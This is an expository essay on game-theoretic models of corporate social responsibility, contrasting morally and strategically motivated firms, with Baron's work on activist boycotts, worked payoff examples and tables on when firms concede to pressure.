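# Morally Motivated and Strategically Motivated Corporate Social Responsibility in Formal Models

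## Three reasons a firm does more than the law requires

Corporate social responsibility, or CSR, is costly conduct by a company that benefits others and that the law doesn't require. A factory might filter its smoke more thoroughly than regulations require, or a clothing brand might pay for inspections of its suppliers. Economists have long asked why firms do this. Someone in charge may care about the result. Or the conduct may be profitable, either because customers like it or because someone has threatened the firm with trouble if it refuses. Since about 2001, economists have used game theory to model these motives separately and work out how firms with different motives behave when activists press them. David Baron of Stanford did much of this work. The distinction has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence companies, several of which profess a public mission as well as a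 commercial one.

*Going Head to Head* (Baron 2003) describes a boycott of Coca-Cola that Greenpeace launched in the summer of 2000, shortly before the Sydney Olympics, which the company was sponsoring. Coca-Cola's dispensing machines used hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which warm the climate, as a refrigerant. Greenpeace Australia drew up a poster of Coke's polar bears on a melting ice cap and urged people to paste it on the machines. Coca-Cola gave way and announced that it would stop using HFCs in refrigeration by the 2004 Athens Olympics. A second drinks company might replace the same refrigerant at the same cost, without being threatened, because its directors worry about the climate. An inspector could not tell the two companies apart by looking at their machines. They differ in what they would have done without outside pressure, and possibly in what they will do once Greenpeace has moved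 on to another issue.

### Private politics

Greenpeace went directly to the company about HFCs in soda machines rather than lobbying the Australian government or the US Congress to outlaw them. Baron calls this kind of direct pressure to change a firm's conduct private politics. Bastianutti's (2011) survey of his work, *Meeting with David Baron and introducing private politics*, quotes his definition of politics as action by which people further their interests "by imposing their will on others". Politics is private when the parties do not rely on lawmaking or law enforcement, though both may be available to them. No one votes, and any settlement comes by mutual agreement.

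The activist in these models is usually an organization, sometimes a large one. In the mid-1990s, Greenpeace had about 3.1 million contributors and a budget of around $140 million. Some activists threaten harm, as Greenpeace did. Others offer expertise or an endorsement. Environmental Defense, for example, set up a task force with McDonald's that in 1991 identified 40 steps for cutting the chain's solid waste by 80 percent. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron 2012) treats confrontation and cooperation as alternative strategies for getting firms to provide social benefits.

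Activists may press a firm directly, even though a law would bind every firm at once, partly because lobbying takes a long time and companies can lobby back. *Private Politics and Public Interest* (2014) quotes Michael Brune, who led the Rainforest Action Network and later the Sierra Club, as saying that companies responded to public opinion more readily than certain legislatures did. In a 2011 lecture that Bastianutti summarizes, Baron argued that governments fail in predictable ways because majority rule and bureaucratic inertia constrain them. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2006) describes activist groups as increasingly giving up public politics for private politics. Companies know, however, that an activist who fails with them can still turn to the legislature.

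An activist has no legal power over a firm. In the model in *Private Politics, Corporate Social Responsibility, and Integrated Strategy* (Baron 2001), an activist's influence comes from the possibility that the public will support the cause. Two campaigns from the magazine article show how much depends on that support. In 1995 Greenpeace opposed Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, a 14,500-ton oil storage facility, in the North Sea. German drivers joined the protest, sales at Shell's stations in Germany fell by 20 to 30 percent, and Shell abandoned the plan in June. In 1982 the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson threatened the brewer Anheuser-Busch with a boycott unless it directed 15 percent of its deposits, wholesale business and purchases to black-owned firms. Beer drinkers can switch brands as easily as drivers can, but the company had a good record on minority employment and good relations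 with black leaders in St. Louis, its home city. A black weekly there attacked Jackson in an editorial, and he never got the agreement he wanted.

The average cost of campaigns like these to firms is hard to estimate. The share-price studies Baron lists have conflicting results: one found that the announcement of 40 boycotts between 1969 and 1991 lowered the targets' share prices, while another found that 54 target firms gained value. Baron suspects that most boycotts fail, but he thinks that counting them misses the effect of the threat. He compares boycotts to presidential vetoes. Congress rewrites bills to avoid a veto, so the small number of vetoes is a poor measure of the veto's power. Firms similarly change their practices to avoid boycotts.

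Game theory models this kind of anticipation using an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each party, such that no party could do better by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. If a firm plans to concede whenever a boycott would cost more than conceding, and the activist plans to threaten such a boycott, the firm may concede before any customer stays away.

### Profit, altruism and threats

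The 2001 article sorts a firm's reasons for spending money on others into profit maximization, altruism and threats by an activist. As an invented example, suppose a safeguard costs a firm $10 million a year. If customers will pay $12 million more for the firm's products once the safeguard is in place, a manager who cares only about profit adopts it, and the firm gains $2 million. If they will pay only $4 million more, the safeguard would lose the firm $6 million, so the same manager doesn't adopt it.

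Then an activist threatens a boycott that would cost the firm $8 million a year. Adopting the safeguard costs a net $6 million, which is less than the boycott would cost, so the manager adopts it. The firm is still worse off than it was before the threat.

Finally, take the activist away and put someone in charge who would willingly give up $7 million a year to see the safeguard in place. This manager adopts it too, at a loss of $6 million that nobody has forced on the firm. (Formal models express such willingness as a moral weight, μ, the profit a manager would give up for one more unit of CSR.)

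The manager who adopted the safeguard to increase sales and the manager who adopted it to avert a boycott both chose the most profitable option, given how everyone else would react. The activist's threat changed which option was most profitable, but the manager was still maximizing profit. A response to threats therefore counts as strategic, even though it doesn't feel like marketing. *Economic Perspectives on Corporate Social Responsibility* (Kitzmueller and Shimshack, 2012), a survey of the economics literature, uses "strategic" in this broad sense, to cover both CSR that responds to customer demand and CSR that hedges against future regulation or activism. Altruism is a different kind of motive, because a manager with convictions would adopt the safeguard even when a profit maximizer would not.

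Threats are still worth distinguishing from ordinary profit-seeking because firms respond to them differently. A firm profits from customers who pay extra for a safeguard and will look for more of them, whereas a boycott threat makes it poorer, so it will look for ways to avoid being threatened. How it does so depends on what it thinks the activist wants. Baron also points out that CSR and private politics alter a firm's competitive position as well as its costs, so a campaign against one firm matters to its rivals.

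Real firms mix these motives. In 1997 John Browne, the head of British Petroleum (BP), told an audience at Stanford that everyone must share responsibility for the world's future, and BP set a goal of cutting its carbon dioxide emissions by 10 percent. One of Browne's assistants gave a more commercial account, saying that gasoline costs much the same everywhere, so drivers choose partly by what they think of the company, and a firm with a relatively bad record might lose business. Both accounts may well be true, since a firm can do some good because it is profitable and then more because its managers believe in it.

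Kitzmueller and Shimshack sort firms by whether the shareholders have social preferences and whether the other people the firm deals with, such as customers, employees and activists, have them. If only the other people do, CSR is strategic. If the shareholders do, they may accept lower profits, or even losses, for the sake of CSR, which Kitzmueller and Shimshack call not-for-profit CSR. Economists treat a manager who spends the firm's money on a cause the shareholders do not share as a separate case, moral hazard. An activist has less reason to distinguish the manager's preferences from the shareholders', because it has to deal with whoever makes the decision, although shareholders may replace a manager who defies them.

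American law gives such managers a good deal of discretion. Reinhardt, Stavins and Vietor (2008), in *Corporate Social Responsibility Through an Economic Lens*, explain that under the business judgment rule courts defer to managers' decisions unless there is negligence or a conflict of interest. In a 1968 case, an Illinois court allowed William Wrigley Jr., president and majority shareholder of the Chicago Cubs, to refuse to install lights at the team's ballpark because he believed night games would be bad for the neighborhood. Shareholders can hardly ever win a challenge if the manager can claim a plausible link to long-run profit. Managers who act on their convictions therefore have a reason to say they are acting for profit. Bastianutti notes that firms that engage in CSR tend to say it makes business sense. We can learn very little from this about why they do it.

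### The quarrel over the word

Writers disagree about whether all of this counts as CSR. Baron's 2001 article, in the passage Bastianutti quotes, defines CSR strictly, as going beyond what the law requires or the market demands, and in Baron's model it "requires" altruistic preferences. Baron later used the term "corporate social performance" for the conduct itself, whatever the motive. According to TIAS's *The economics and politics of corporate social performance* (2009), a summary of a paper he wrote with Maretno Harjoto and Hoje Jo, conduct qualifies as social performance if it goes beyond law and regulation and involves private redistribution or the private provision of public goods, which are goods such as clean air that benefit people whether or not they pay.

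Baron holds the strict view because he takes "responsibility" to mean duty, and a firm that gives in to a boycott has not fulfilled a duty. His examples of morally motivated conduct include Unilever's departure from Bulgaria over bribery and Google's stand on censorship in China, although Bastianutti adds that economic motives surely played a part in both. Baron thinks most corporate social performance is strategic, so little of it counts as CSR under his strict definition.

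Reinhardt and colleagues use the legal scholar Einer Elhauge's definition of CSR as "sacrificing profits in the social interest". This excludes the safeguard that brings in enough sales to cover its cost. Whether it includes Coca-Cola's case depends on the baseline, which the definition doesn't specify. The company gave up profit compared with a world without Greenpeace, but it may have saved some compared with enduring the boycott.

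Most economists define CSR by conduct alone. Kitzmueller and Shimshack define it as social or environmental behavior that goes beyond legal requirements, and they explicitly contrast this with Baron's definition, which depends on motive. They consider motive necessary only for explaining how the conduct came about. In *Essays on the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, Martin (2017) likewise counts any public good that a firm voluntarily bundles with its product as CSR, and then asks whether strategy or the managers' own motivation produced it.

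The conduct-based definition is more practical because outsiders can observe conduct but have to guess at motives. Under the strict definition, nobody could say whether Coca-Cola's new machines were CSR without knowing the directors' motives. Baron's definition does avoid grouping together things that behave differently, but adding an adjective to "CSR" can make the same distinction. Confusingly, Kitzmueller and Shimshack credit the phrase "strategic CSR" to the same 2001 article, though the phrase is nearly a contradiction under its strict definition.

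From here on, CSR means costly conduct that benefits others and goes beyond what the law requires, whatever the motive. CSR is strategic when the firm chooses it because it raises profit or averts a loss, including a loss that activists threaten. It is morally motivated when it exceeds the profit-maximizing level because the manager or owner values the conduct or its result. Baron's "corporate social performance" means the same as CSR in this sense.

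### Why motive matters to someone who only wants results

The directors' motives matter to an activist who wants HFCs out of drinks machines because they affect what the activist can get. The first difference is in what the firm does without pressure. In the example, the manager who would give up $7 million adopts the safeguard at a loss of $6 million even if nobody campaigns for it, so a campaign would waste money. The profit maximizer facing the same loss does nothing until an activist threatens the firm.

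Motive also affects how readily a firm concedes to pressure. A manager with weaker convictions might give up only $5 million for the safeguard. Because the safeguard costs $6 million, the firm does not adopt it unprompted, but it does so under any threat that would cost it more than $1 million. The profit maximizer adopts the safeguard only when the threat exceeds $6 million. Principled firms can therefore be tempting targets. In the model in *A Positive Theory of Moral Management, Social Pressure, and Corporate Social Performance* (Baron 2009), an activist is more likely to target the morally motivated firm if the public cannot tell the two motives apart.

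This calculation depends on the manager and the activist wanting the same thing, which they sometimes don't. The chairman of Shell Germany told Greenpeace that, according to studies, sinking the Brent Spar was the best option for the environment. A manager who believed that would have had a moral reason to hold out against Greenpeace longer than one who said it without believing it.

Pressure on a firm sometimes ends. *Shareholder-Driven CSR Tries to Outmaneuver the Polity* (Roe, 2025) traces the rise and fall of shareholders' pressure on companies over issues such as climate change. If the $8 million threat disappears, the profit maximizer and the manager who valued the safeguard at $5 million both have reason to drop it, since it loses $6 million a year. Only the manager who would have adopted it without the threat can be counted on to keep it.

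A strategic firm may still keep its promise for two reasons. It may have already spent most of the money, so a company that has bought new refrigeration equipment gains little by going back on its promise. Or it may expect the activist to return. Soon after Shell gave in, an article in *Nature* concluded that dumping the Brent Spar at sea would probably have done minimal harm, and that September the head of Greenpeace UK apologized for overestimating the oil sludge on board (Greenpeace had put it at 5,000 tons, Shell at about 100). Shell kept to its decision anyway, and the structure became part of a quay in Norway.

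## How moral preferences enter a manager's decision

The safeguard in the earlier example was a yes-or-no choice, but most CSR comes in degrees. A factory can filter a little more of its smoke or a lot more. Economists therefore give the manager a payoff, a quantity she tries to make as large as possible, and work out how much CSR achieves that. Martin uses a simple one:

payoff = Π(s) + μs

The letter s stands for the amount of CSR, such as the tons of soot the factory keeps out of the air beyond what the law requires. Π(s) is the firm's profit at that level of CSR, including all of CSR's effects on sales and costs. The moral weight μ is the profit the manager would give up for one more unit of CSR. It excludes whatever customers pay for cleaner production, because Π already includes that. A pure profit maximizer has a μ of zero.

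Suppose profit, in millions of dollars, is 10 + 2s − s², where s is the amount of CSR. Customers pay $2 million for each unit of CSR, but each additional unit costs the firm more than the last, because the total cost is s². Profit therefore changes at a rate of 2 − 2s per unit of CSR. A profit maximizer increases CSR until this rate falls to zero, at s = 1, and earns $11 million. A manager with μ = 1 will give up at most $1 million of profit for another unit, so she continues until the rate reaches −1, at s = 1.5. Profit is then $10.75 million, so her moral preference costs the firm $0.25 million.

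With this profit function, a manager chooses s = 1 + μ/2 and gives up μ²/4 in profit. Mild convictions cost the firm almost nothing because profit barely changes near its peak. At μ = 0.1, the firm loses $2,500. But a manager whose convictions are very strong (μ of about 6.6) would choose 4.3 units, leaving no profit. Martin assumes that no manager goes that far.

A manager's μ depends on her pay as well as her moral preferences. Martin shows that if she receives a share ω of profit and personally values a unit of CSR at θ, then μ = θ/ω. A manager who would pay $10,000 of her own money for a unit and receives 1 percent of profit has a μ of $1 million. If her share rises to 10 percent, μ falls to $100,000, even though her moral preferences haven't changed.

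### Four kinds of moral preference

The formula doesn't specify why the manager values CSR, but her reasons matter once the model includes rivals and activists. She may enjoy doing good herself, however much good others do, which economists call warm glow. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, modeled donors who give partly for this reason. Martin interprets μ as warm glow and shows that a manager behaves in nearly the same way if guilt about doing too little CSR makes her enjoy profit less.

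Another manager may want cleaner air and not care which firm's filters produce it. Her moral term depends on total CSR, her own plus her rival's. Martin points out that if she puts a fixed value on each unit of the rival's CSR, she makes the same choices as if she cared only about her own. Her choices differ only if additional units matter less to her as the total rises, or if her conduct affects what the rival does.

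A duty can work as a fixed limit, where the manager maximizes profit but never lets s fall below the level she considers obligatory. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (2023) gives a deliberately simplified contrast in which duties are absolute matters of right and wrong, while outcome-based ethics adds up well-being and can therefore compare options.

Finally, a manager's altruism may depend on others doing their part. She installs filters if her competitors do, but otherwise feels no obligation to. *Reciprocity* (Sugden, 1984) gave an early theory of this kind for voluntary contributions to public goods.

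Psychologists group these motives differently. *Four Motives for Community Involvement* (Batson, Ahmad and Tsang, 2002) classifies them by ultimate goal, which may be one's own welfare (egoism), the welfare of other individuals, the welfare of a group, or upholding a moral principle. Warm glow arguably counts as egoism, since the manager seeks her own satisfaction. Reciprocity has no category of its own because it concerns the conditions under which someone acts rather than her goal.

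### When a rival does more

Four hypothetical managers have the profit function above, and each chooses 1.5 units of CSR while facing a rival that also does 1.5. The warm-glow manager has μ = 1. For the outcome-minded manager, another unit of CSR is worth 4 minus the two firms' total, because further cleaning matters less as the air gets cleaner. The duty-bound manager never goes below 1.5. The reciprocating manager's moral weight is two-thirds of her rival's CSR.

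The table shows each manager's choice when the rival does less or more. The last column keeps the rival at 1.5 units and shows the loss that an activist's threat must exceed to get each manager to do 2 units.

| Manager | Rival does 0 | Rival does 1.5 | Rival does 3 | Threat needed for 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit maximizer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warm glow | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Outcome-minded | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.375 |
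| Duty-bound | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Reciprocating | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 |

When the rival doubles its CSR, the outcome-minded manager cuts back to the profit-maximizing level, so total CSR rises from 3 to 4 instead of the 4.5 it would have reached without the cut. The reciprocating manager does more CSR in response, which brings the total to 5.

Research on charity suggests that few people are purely outcome-minded. Andreoni argued that if donors cared only about the total given, the fraction of people contributing would shrink toward zero as the economy grew. That is hard to reconcile with the many small donors to the American Red Cross. A donor who cared only about the total would also cut her gift by a dollar for every dollar the government taxed from her and gave to the cause. Field studies find much smaller cuts, as one would expect if donors also get a warm glow from giving. Managers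 may differ from donors, and an outcome-minded manager in an industry with two firms has far more effect on the total than one donor among millions.

The table leaves out any effect of the rival's CSR on profit. In Martin's model of two competing firms, more CSR by one makes CSR less profitable for the other, so even a warm-glow manager does somewhat less when the rival does more.

### When a rival would do the harm anyway

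If a manager turns down a dirty contract, a competitor may take it and do the harm instead. A warm-glow manager still refuses, because she values not doing the harm herself. A duty-bound manager also refuses if her limit concerns her own conduct.

An outcome-minded manager has to estimate how much of the harm she avoids the competitor would replace. If it replaces a share k, each unit of her CSR achieves only 1 − k units of good, and her effective moral weight falls from μ to μ(1 − k). With μ = 1 and half the harm replaced, she does 1.25 units instead of 1.5. If the competitor replaces all of it, she acts like a profit maximizer. If the competitor would do the job less carefully than she would, she may have a moral reason to take the contract. A reciprocating manager may also take it, but her reason is that the competitor isn't doing its part.

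Much therefore depends on k, and managers have an interest in overestimating it. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) discusses employers who tell reluctant mathematicians that if they don't do a job, someone else will. The employer can truthfully claim only that someone else might. A replacement may be hard to find, take a long time to bring in, or do the work less well, and each of these lowers k. The primer also suggests that a person might refuse a job on learning that everyone else has refused it. A reciprocating manager would do the same.

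### When an activist adds a threat

Suppose an activist demands 2 units of CSR, which would leave a profit of 10. The profit maximizer gives up 1 by agreeing, so she agrees only if the threatened loss is greater than 1. The warm-glow manager gives up 0.75 in profit but values the extra half unit of CSR at 0.5, so a threat of just over 0.25 is enough. The duty-bound manager also gives up 0.75 but sees no moral value in exceeding her limit, so she agrees only if the threatened loss is greater than 0.75. No threat, however large, could make her do less than 1.5 units.

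The reciprocating manager's response depends on whom else the activist presses. If the campaign also brings her rival up to 2 units, her moral weight rises and she would do about 1.67 units without a threat. A threat of just over 0.11 is then enough to bring her to 2.

These figures assume that CSR under threat feels as good as CSR done freely, which it may not. Evren and Minardi (2011) describe warm glow as a preference for having the freedom to be selfish, even when a person plans not to use it. If so, a threat could remove the warm glow by making selfishness too expensive. If the warm-glow manager gets no satisfaction from the extra half unit, the threat must exceed 0.75 to make her give in. If giving in removes her satisfaction in all of the firm's CSR, the threat must exceed 2.25, which is more than it would take to make a profit maximizer give in.

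A manager who cares about outcomes rather than the warm glow of acting well will care what a penalty accomplishes. In *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026), consumers who attend to consequences have fewer moral qualms about a harmful purchase when the revenue from a fine goes toward restitution. By the same logic, a fine that pays for cleaning the air would ease this manager's conscience, while a boycott that only costs her sales would not. The paper also discusses a case its model can't account for, in which a fine led to more of the conduct it penalized and the increase persisted after the fine ended. Perhaps pressure sometimes changes how much weight people give to moral concerns.

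An activist might also raise the moral weight. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) describes a model by Levitt and List that adds a moral term to a person's material payoff, and this term depends partly on whether other people can observe the action. If managers have such preferences, publicity could influence them even when the firm loses no sales. But in Martin's formula the moral weight μ is fixed, so outside pressure can work only through profit.

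### Baron's model of reciprocal altruism

*Morally Motivated Self-Regulation* (Baron 2010) makes altruism reciprocal and dependent on socioeconomic distance, so citizens care more about people whose social and economic position is close to their own. In the payoff formula, a manager would have a separate μ for each group her firm affects. She might put a weight of 1 on soot in her own town and 0.2 on soot near a similar plant abroad. With the same profit function at each plant, she would do 1.5 units of CSR at home and 1.1 abroad.

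"Self-regulation" here means much the same conduct as Baron's "corporate social performance". It suffers from free-riding, as people leave others to contribute. Reciprocity makes this worse in one respect, because people who would gladly contribute alongside others stop contributing when they see free-riding. Baron asks how much organizations can do about free-riding.

In the model, organizations that run social labels or certify good conduct can expand self-regulation, but only up to the level that unconditional altruism would produce. Competition between two of the reciprocating managers from the table illustrates a possible reason for this limit. If each believes the other does nothing, both do 1 unit. Once credible labels let them see each other's conduct, both settle at 1.5 units, where each is content to match the other and has no reason to do more.

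Labels matter most where buyers cannot check a firm's conduct. In *Credence attributes, voluntary organizations, and social pressure*, Baron (2011) studies attributes that customers can't observe even after using the product, such as how a supplier treats its workers. Some firms have formed voluntary organizations to vouch for such attributes, and a firm with credible assurance can set its product apart.

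In the 2010 model, organizations that enforce conduct expand self-regulation more than labels do, and for-profit enforcers are more aggressive than nonprofit ones. Social pressure from activist groups also expands self-regulation. A reciprocating manager therefore has a reason to welcome a campaign against her competitors even if they lose no business from it, because she becomes more willing to self-regulate when they do.

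### Can a manager trade conscience for profit?

A manager with any finite μ would act against her conscience for enough extra profit, whereas a manager with a strict duty would refuse any amount. The manager with μ = 1 has a payoff of 12.25 at her preferred level of CSR and 10 if the firm does none, so she would abandon CSR altogether for more than $2.25 million in extra profit.

The managers also respond differently to changes in costs and in what customers pay. Suppose the cost of CSR doubles, making profit 10 + 2s − 2s². The profit maximizer cuts back from 1 unit to 0.5, and the manager with μ = 1 from 1.5 to 0.75. The duty-bound manager stays at 1.5, which now costs her firm 2 in profit instead of 0.25. If costs instead stay the same and customers start paying 4 per unit, the profit maximizer does 2 units and the manager with μ = 1 does 2.5. The duty-bound manager also does 2, because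 the profit-maximizing amount now exceeds her minimum of 1.5.

Martin motivates the formula partly with a passage from the management scholar Archie Carroll, who wrote that moral managers pursue profit "only within the confines of sound legal and ethical precepts". That passage describes a limit, which μs represents poorly. Martin cautions, however, that moral management need not come from a sense of duty.

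Economists can represent a duty in a payoff by making the payoff infinitely bad whenever s falls below the limit. Isaac (1997), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, defends the general practice of putting moral concerns in a utility function, but warns that a person's goals or rules may not cohere, which could make her behavior inconsistent. For example, a manager who thinks she must never pollute and must never lay anyone off has no acceptable option when the only way to stop polluting is to close the plant.

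*Moral Consumers and the Environment* models a less strict kind of duty, in which a person's self-image depends on how far she falls short of an ideal action, the one that would be best for society if everybody took it. She can weigh this duty against its cost and fall a little short when the ideal action is expensive. Many real managers are probably like this, holding less firmly to their principles when doing so becomes extremely expensive.

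Several later results assume that a manager weighs moral concerns against profit rather than treating them as a fixed limit. A manager's morals make her a more attractive target for an activist only if she values the extra CSR that the activist demands, and a duty-bound manager who has already reached her limit doesn't. The argument that owners gain by appointing a mildly moral manager relies on the first units of extra CSR costing almost nothing, whereas a fixed limit may be expensive from the start. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole find that intense competition need not erode ethical conduct, but they model managers who care about consequences. Whether a mission-driven company's charter sets a weight or a limit matters a great deal, because an outsider can bargain over a weight.

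## What an activist demands and when each type of firm concedes

In Baron and Diermeier's model, a firm already does some amount x_0 of whatever an activist cares about, such as keeping soot out of the air. (They write x where the earlier examples wrote s.) The activist runs a campaign that demands a higher amount, x_D, promises a reward worth r to the firm if it accepts, perhaps an endorsement, and threatens harm h if it refuses, perhaps a boycott. The firm can accept or refuse, but it can't make a counteroffer.

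A firm that cares only about profit, written π, concedes if

π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x_0) − h

Suppose meeting an activist's demand would cut a firm's annual profit from $10 million to $9 million, and the activist's endorsement is worth $0.3 million to the firm. Conceding leaves the firm with $9.3 million. If refusing would bring a boycott that costs $0.5 million, the firm would keep $9.5 million, so it refuses. If the boycott would cost $0.8 million, refusing would leave only $9.2 million, so the firm concedes. Its choice depends only on the sum of the endorsement's value and the boycott's cost, which must be at least $1 million for it to concede.

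Baron and Diermeier distinguish recalcitrant firms, which won't concede on any terms, from responsive firms, which concede when the terms make it worthwhile. The activist can't see which kind it faces, so it works with a probability p, called the target's responsiveness, that the firm is responsive. The fast food chain KFC was hard to judge in this way. According to the Honolulu Advertiser, KFC refused to give in to People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), an animal rights group, and claimed that it had to bring in extra staff during PETA's protests because sales went up, which could have been true or a bluff. Meanwhile, KFC's franchisees in Canada, with about 750 restaurants, had agreed to buy chickens from suppliers that used the slaughter method PETA preferred.

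The activist chooses the campaign that gives it the highest expected payoff:

u = p[v(x_D) − c(r)] + (1 − p)[v(x_0) − g(h)]

Here v is the value the activist puts on the firm's conduct, c(r) is what the activist spends to provide the reward, and g(h) is what it spends to inflict the harm. The activist pays for the reward only if the firm concedes and for the harm only if the firm refuses. It leaves the firm alone if no campaign gives it more than v(x_0), its payoff from doing nothing.

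### How much to promise and how much to threaten

An activist that knows the firm's costs won't offer or threaten more than it needs to, so the reward and the harm together exactly cover the firm's cost of conceding. Baron and Diermeier work through an example in which each unit of improvement is worth γ to the activist and costs the firm η in profit. The reward costs the activist αr² and the harm costs it βh², so each addition to either is more expensive than the last. The largest improvement the activist can get is then

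x_D − x_0 = (r + h)/η

Another dollar of reward lets the activist demand 1/η more, which is worth γ/η to it. The extra improvement and the extra spending both happen only if the firm concedes, so p makes no difference to how large the reward should be. The activist raises the reward until its marginal cost, 2αr, equals γ/η. This gives

r* = γ/(2ηα)

With harm, p does matter. A bigger threat brings more improvement if the firm concedes, which has probability p, but costs the activist money only if the firm refuses, which has probability 1 − p. The activist raises the threat until (1 − p)2βh equals pγ/η, so

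h* = pγ/(2ηβ(1 − p))

The demand follows from the two:

x_D* = x_0 + (r* + h*)/η

If γ, α, β and η all equal 1 and p is 0.5, with everything measured in millions of dollars, the reward and the harm are 0.5 each and the demand is 1 unit above current practice. If the firm concedes, the activist gains 1 and spends 0.25 on the reward. If the firm refuses, the activist spends 0.25 on the harm and gets nothing. The activist's expected net gain is 0.25.

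The firm doesn't benefit from the reward, because an activist that offers one demands more in exchange. Conceding costs the firm 1 in profit and brings in 0.5, so it ends up 0.5 worse off, the same as if it refused and suffered the harm. This result depends on the activist's power to make a single final offer. A firm that could negotiate would presumably keep part of the reward.

If the activist is more confident that the firm is responsive, with p = 0.75, the reward stays at 0.5, but the threatened harm triples to 1.5 and the demand rises to 2 units above current practice. The harm triples because it is proportional to the odds that the firm will concede, which rise from 1:1 to 3:1. The activist's net gain rises from 0.25 to 0.75. In Baron and Diermeier's more general version of the model, greater responsiveness also leads to larger demands and threats, but its effect on the reward is ambiguous.

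As p approaches 1, the threat in the formula grows without limit, because the activist almost never has to carry it out. In practice the threat can't be unlimited, because once a firm has refused, a boycott costs the activist money and no longer changes the firm's answer, so the activist is tempted to skip it. Baron and Diermeier's solution is repeated campaigns, in which the activist has to punish this target if it wants the next one to believe its threats. Even so, they find that when p is high enough, the threat in the formula is too large for the activist to have reason to carry it out. The firms most exposed to campaigns will therefore face a milder threat than the formula gives.

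Being able to concede can hurt a firm. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad study a longer contest in which activists keep up a costly boycott in the hope that the firm will regulate itself. When there is no government regulator, the firm would be better off if it could not self-regulate, because the activists would then have no concession to hope for. When there is a regulator, the firm benefits from being able to self-regulate, and it does so to head off a law.

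Costs determine the mix of promises and threats. If inflicting harm becomes half as expensive (β = 0.5), the threatened harm in the original example doubles to 1 and the demand rises to 1.5 units. Technology that makes boycotts cheaper to organize, as the internet may have done, should therefore lead activists to demand and threaten more. Most corporate campaigns rely on threats alone, according to *Private Politics and Public Interest*. One reason is that rewards are expensive. Baron and Diermeier also suggest that rewards may attract investment to the business the activist objects to by making it more profitable, whereas harm discourages investment. They add that threats give firms a reason to improve before anyone campaigns against them.

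Activists that only reward or only threaten can still survive. In the original example, either kind gets half a unit of improvement, and an activist that uses both tools gets a full unit. But the expected net gain equals the expected spending in every case, so donors get the same return per dollar from all three.

### Giving the manager a moral weight

The firms in Baron and Diermeier's model have no moral preferences. A simple way to add them is to give the manager a moral weight μ on the conduct the activist demands. This lowers her net cost of conceding from η to η − μ per unit, so η − μ replaces η in all the formulas above. This extension is an illustration and not one of Baron and Diermeier's findings.

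The table keeps γ, α, β and η at 1. The demand is the number of units above current practice.

| Moral weight μ | Responsiveness p | Reward | Threatened harm | Demand | Activist's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1.56 | 0.39 |
| −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 1.88 | 3.13 | 1.17 |

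A moral weight of 0.2 lowers the firm's net cost of conceding by a fifth but raises the activist's demand by more than half. At the lower net cost, a given amount of pressure produces 1.25 times as much improvement, and because pressure is more productive, the activist applies 1.25 times as much of it. Together, these effects make the demand about 1.56 times as large. In Baron's 2009 model of moral management, the morally managed firm is likewise the softer target.

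In this model, the activist threatens more harm to a manager who shares its values than to a profit maximizer. She also loses more from the campaign, 0.63 (counting both profit and her moral satisfaction) compared with the profit maximizer's 0.5.

Her shareholders do worse still. Meeting the demand costs the firm 1.56 in profit and brings in a reward of 0.63, for a loss of 0.94, whereas the boycott would have cost it 0.63 if she had refused. She concedes because she values the improvement itself at 0.31, which makes up the difference for her. Shareholders who care only about money would have wanted her to refuse.

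The two types of firm therefore respond differently to the same campaign. A morally managed firm would readily accept the campaign designed for a profit maximizer, since meeting that demand has a net cost to her of 0.8 and the reward and harm add up to 1. A profit maximizer would refuse the campaign designed for her, because it demands 1.56 units and puts only 1.25 of reward and harm behind them. An activist that wrongly takes a profit maximizer for a sympathizer gets nothing and has to pay for a boycott. (How an activist might learn a firm's type from its conduct is a separate problem.)

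The moral weight μ and responsiveness p both make a firm softer, but μ changes the terms on which a manager will concede, while p is the activist's estimate of the probability that she will concede at all. A manager known for her principles might raise both. If her moral weight is 0.2 and her reputation raises p from 0.5 to 0.75, the activist demands more than three times what it would demand of a profit maximizer at p = 0.5. In these examples, the change in p affects the demand more than the change in μ does.

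All of this assumes that the two firms start from the same current practice. That makes sense when each unit of improvement costs the same, because a manager whose moral weight is below that cost does no more than the profit maximizer until someone pressures her. It makes less sense when each unit costs more than the last. In the earlier example with a profit of 10 + 2s − s², the profit maximizer does 1 unit of CSR without pressure, and the manager with μ = 1 does 1.5. Pressure worth 0.25 then moves each of them by half a unit, to 1.5 and 2. The manager concedes no more than the profit maximizer because she had already made every improvement that she valued at more than its cost in profit.

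In that case, she is the easier target if the activist wants a firm to reach a fixed standard of 2 units, because she starts closer to it. An activist that wants the largest possible change from the firm's current level has no reason to prefer her.

### Morals that don't fit the demand

As μ approaches η in the illustration, the manager loses almost nothing by conceding each unit, and the activist's demand grows without limit. At μ = 0.9 the demand would be 100 units, but this large number results from assuming that every unit costs the same. Once μ reaches η, the firm acts without being asked, and the activist gains nothing from a campaign. The best target in this model is a manager who cares about the cause but not quite enough to act without pressure.

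A manager may also oppose the demand on moral grounds. Suppose she thinks that meeting it would do harm, and she would give up $0.2 million per unit to avoid doing so. Her moral weight on the demand is −0.2, so the net cost of conceding is 1.2. The activist then demands only 0.69 units and expects to gain 0.17, less than it would from a manager with no morals.

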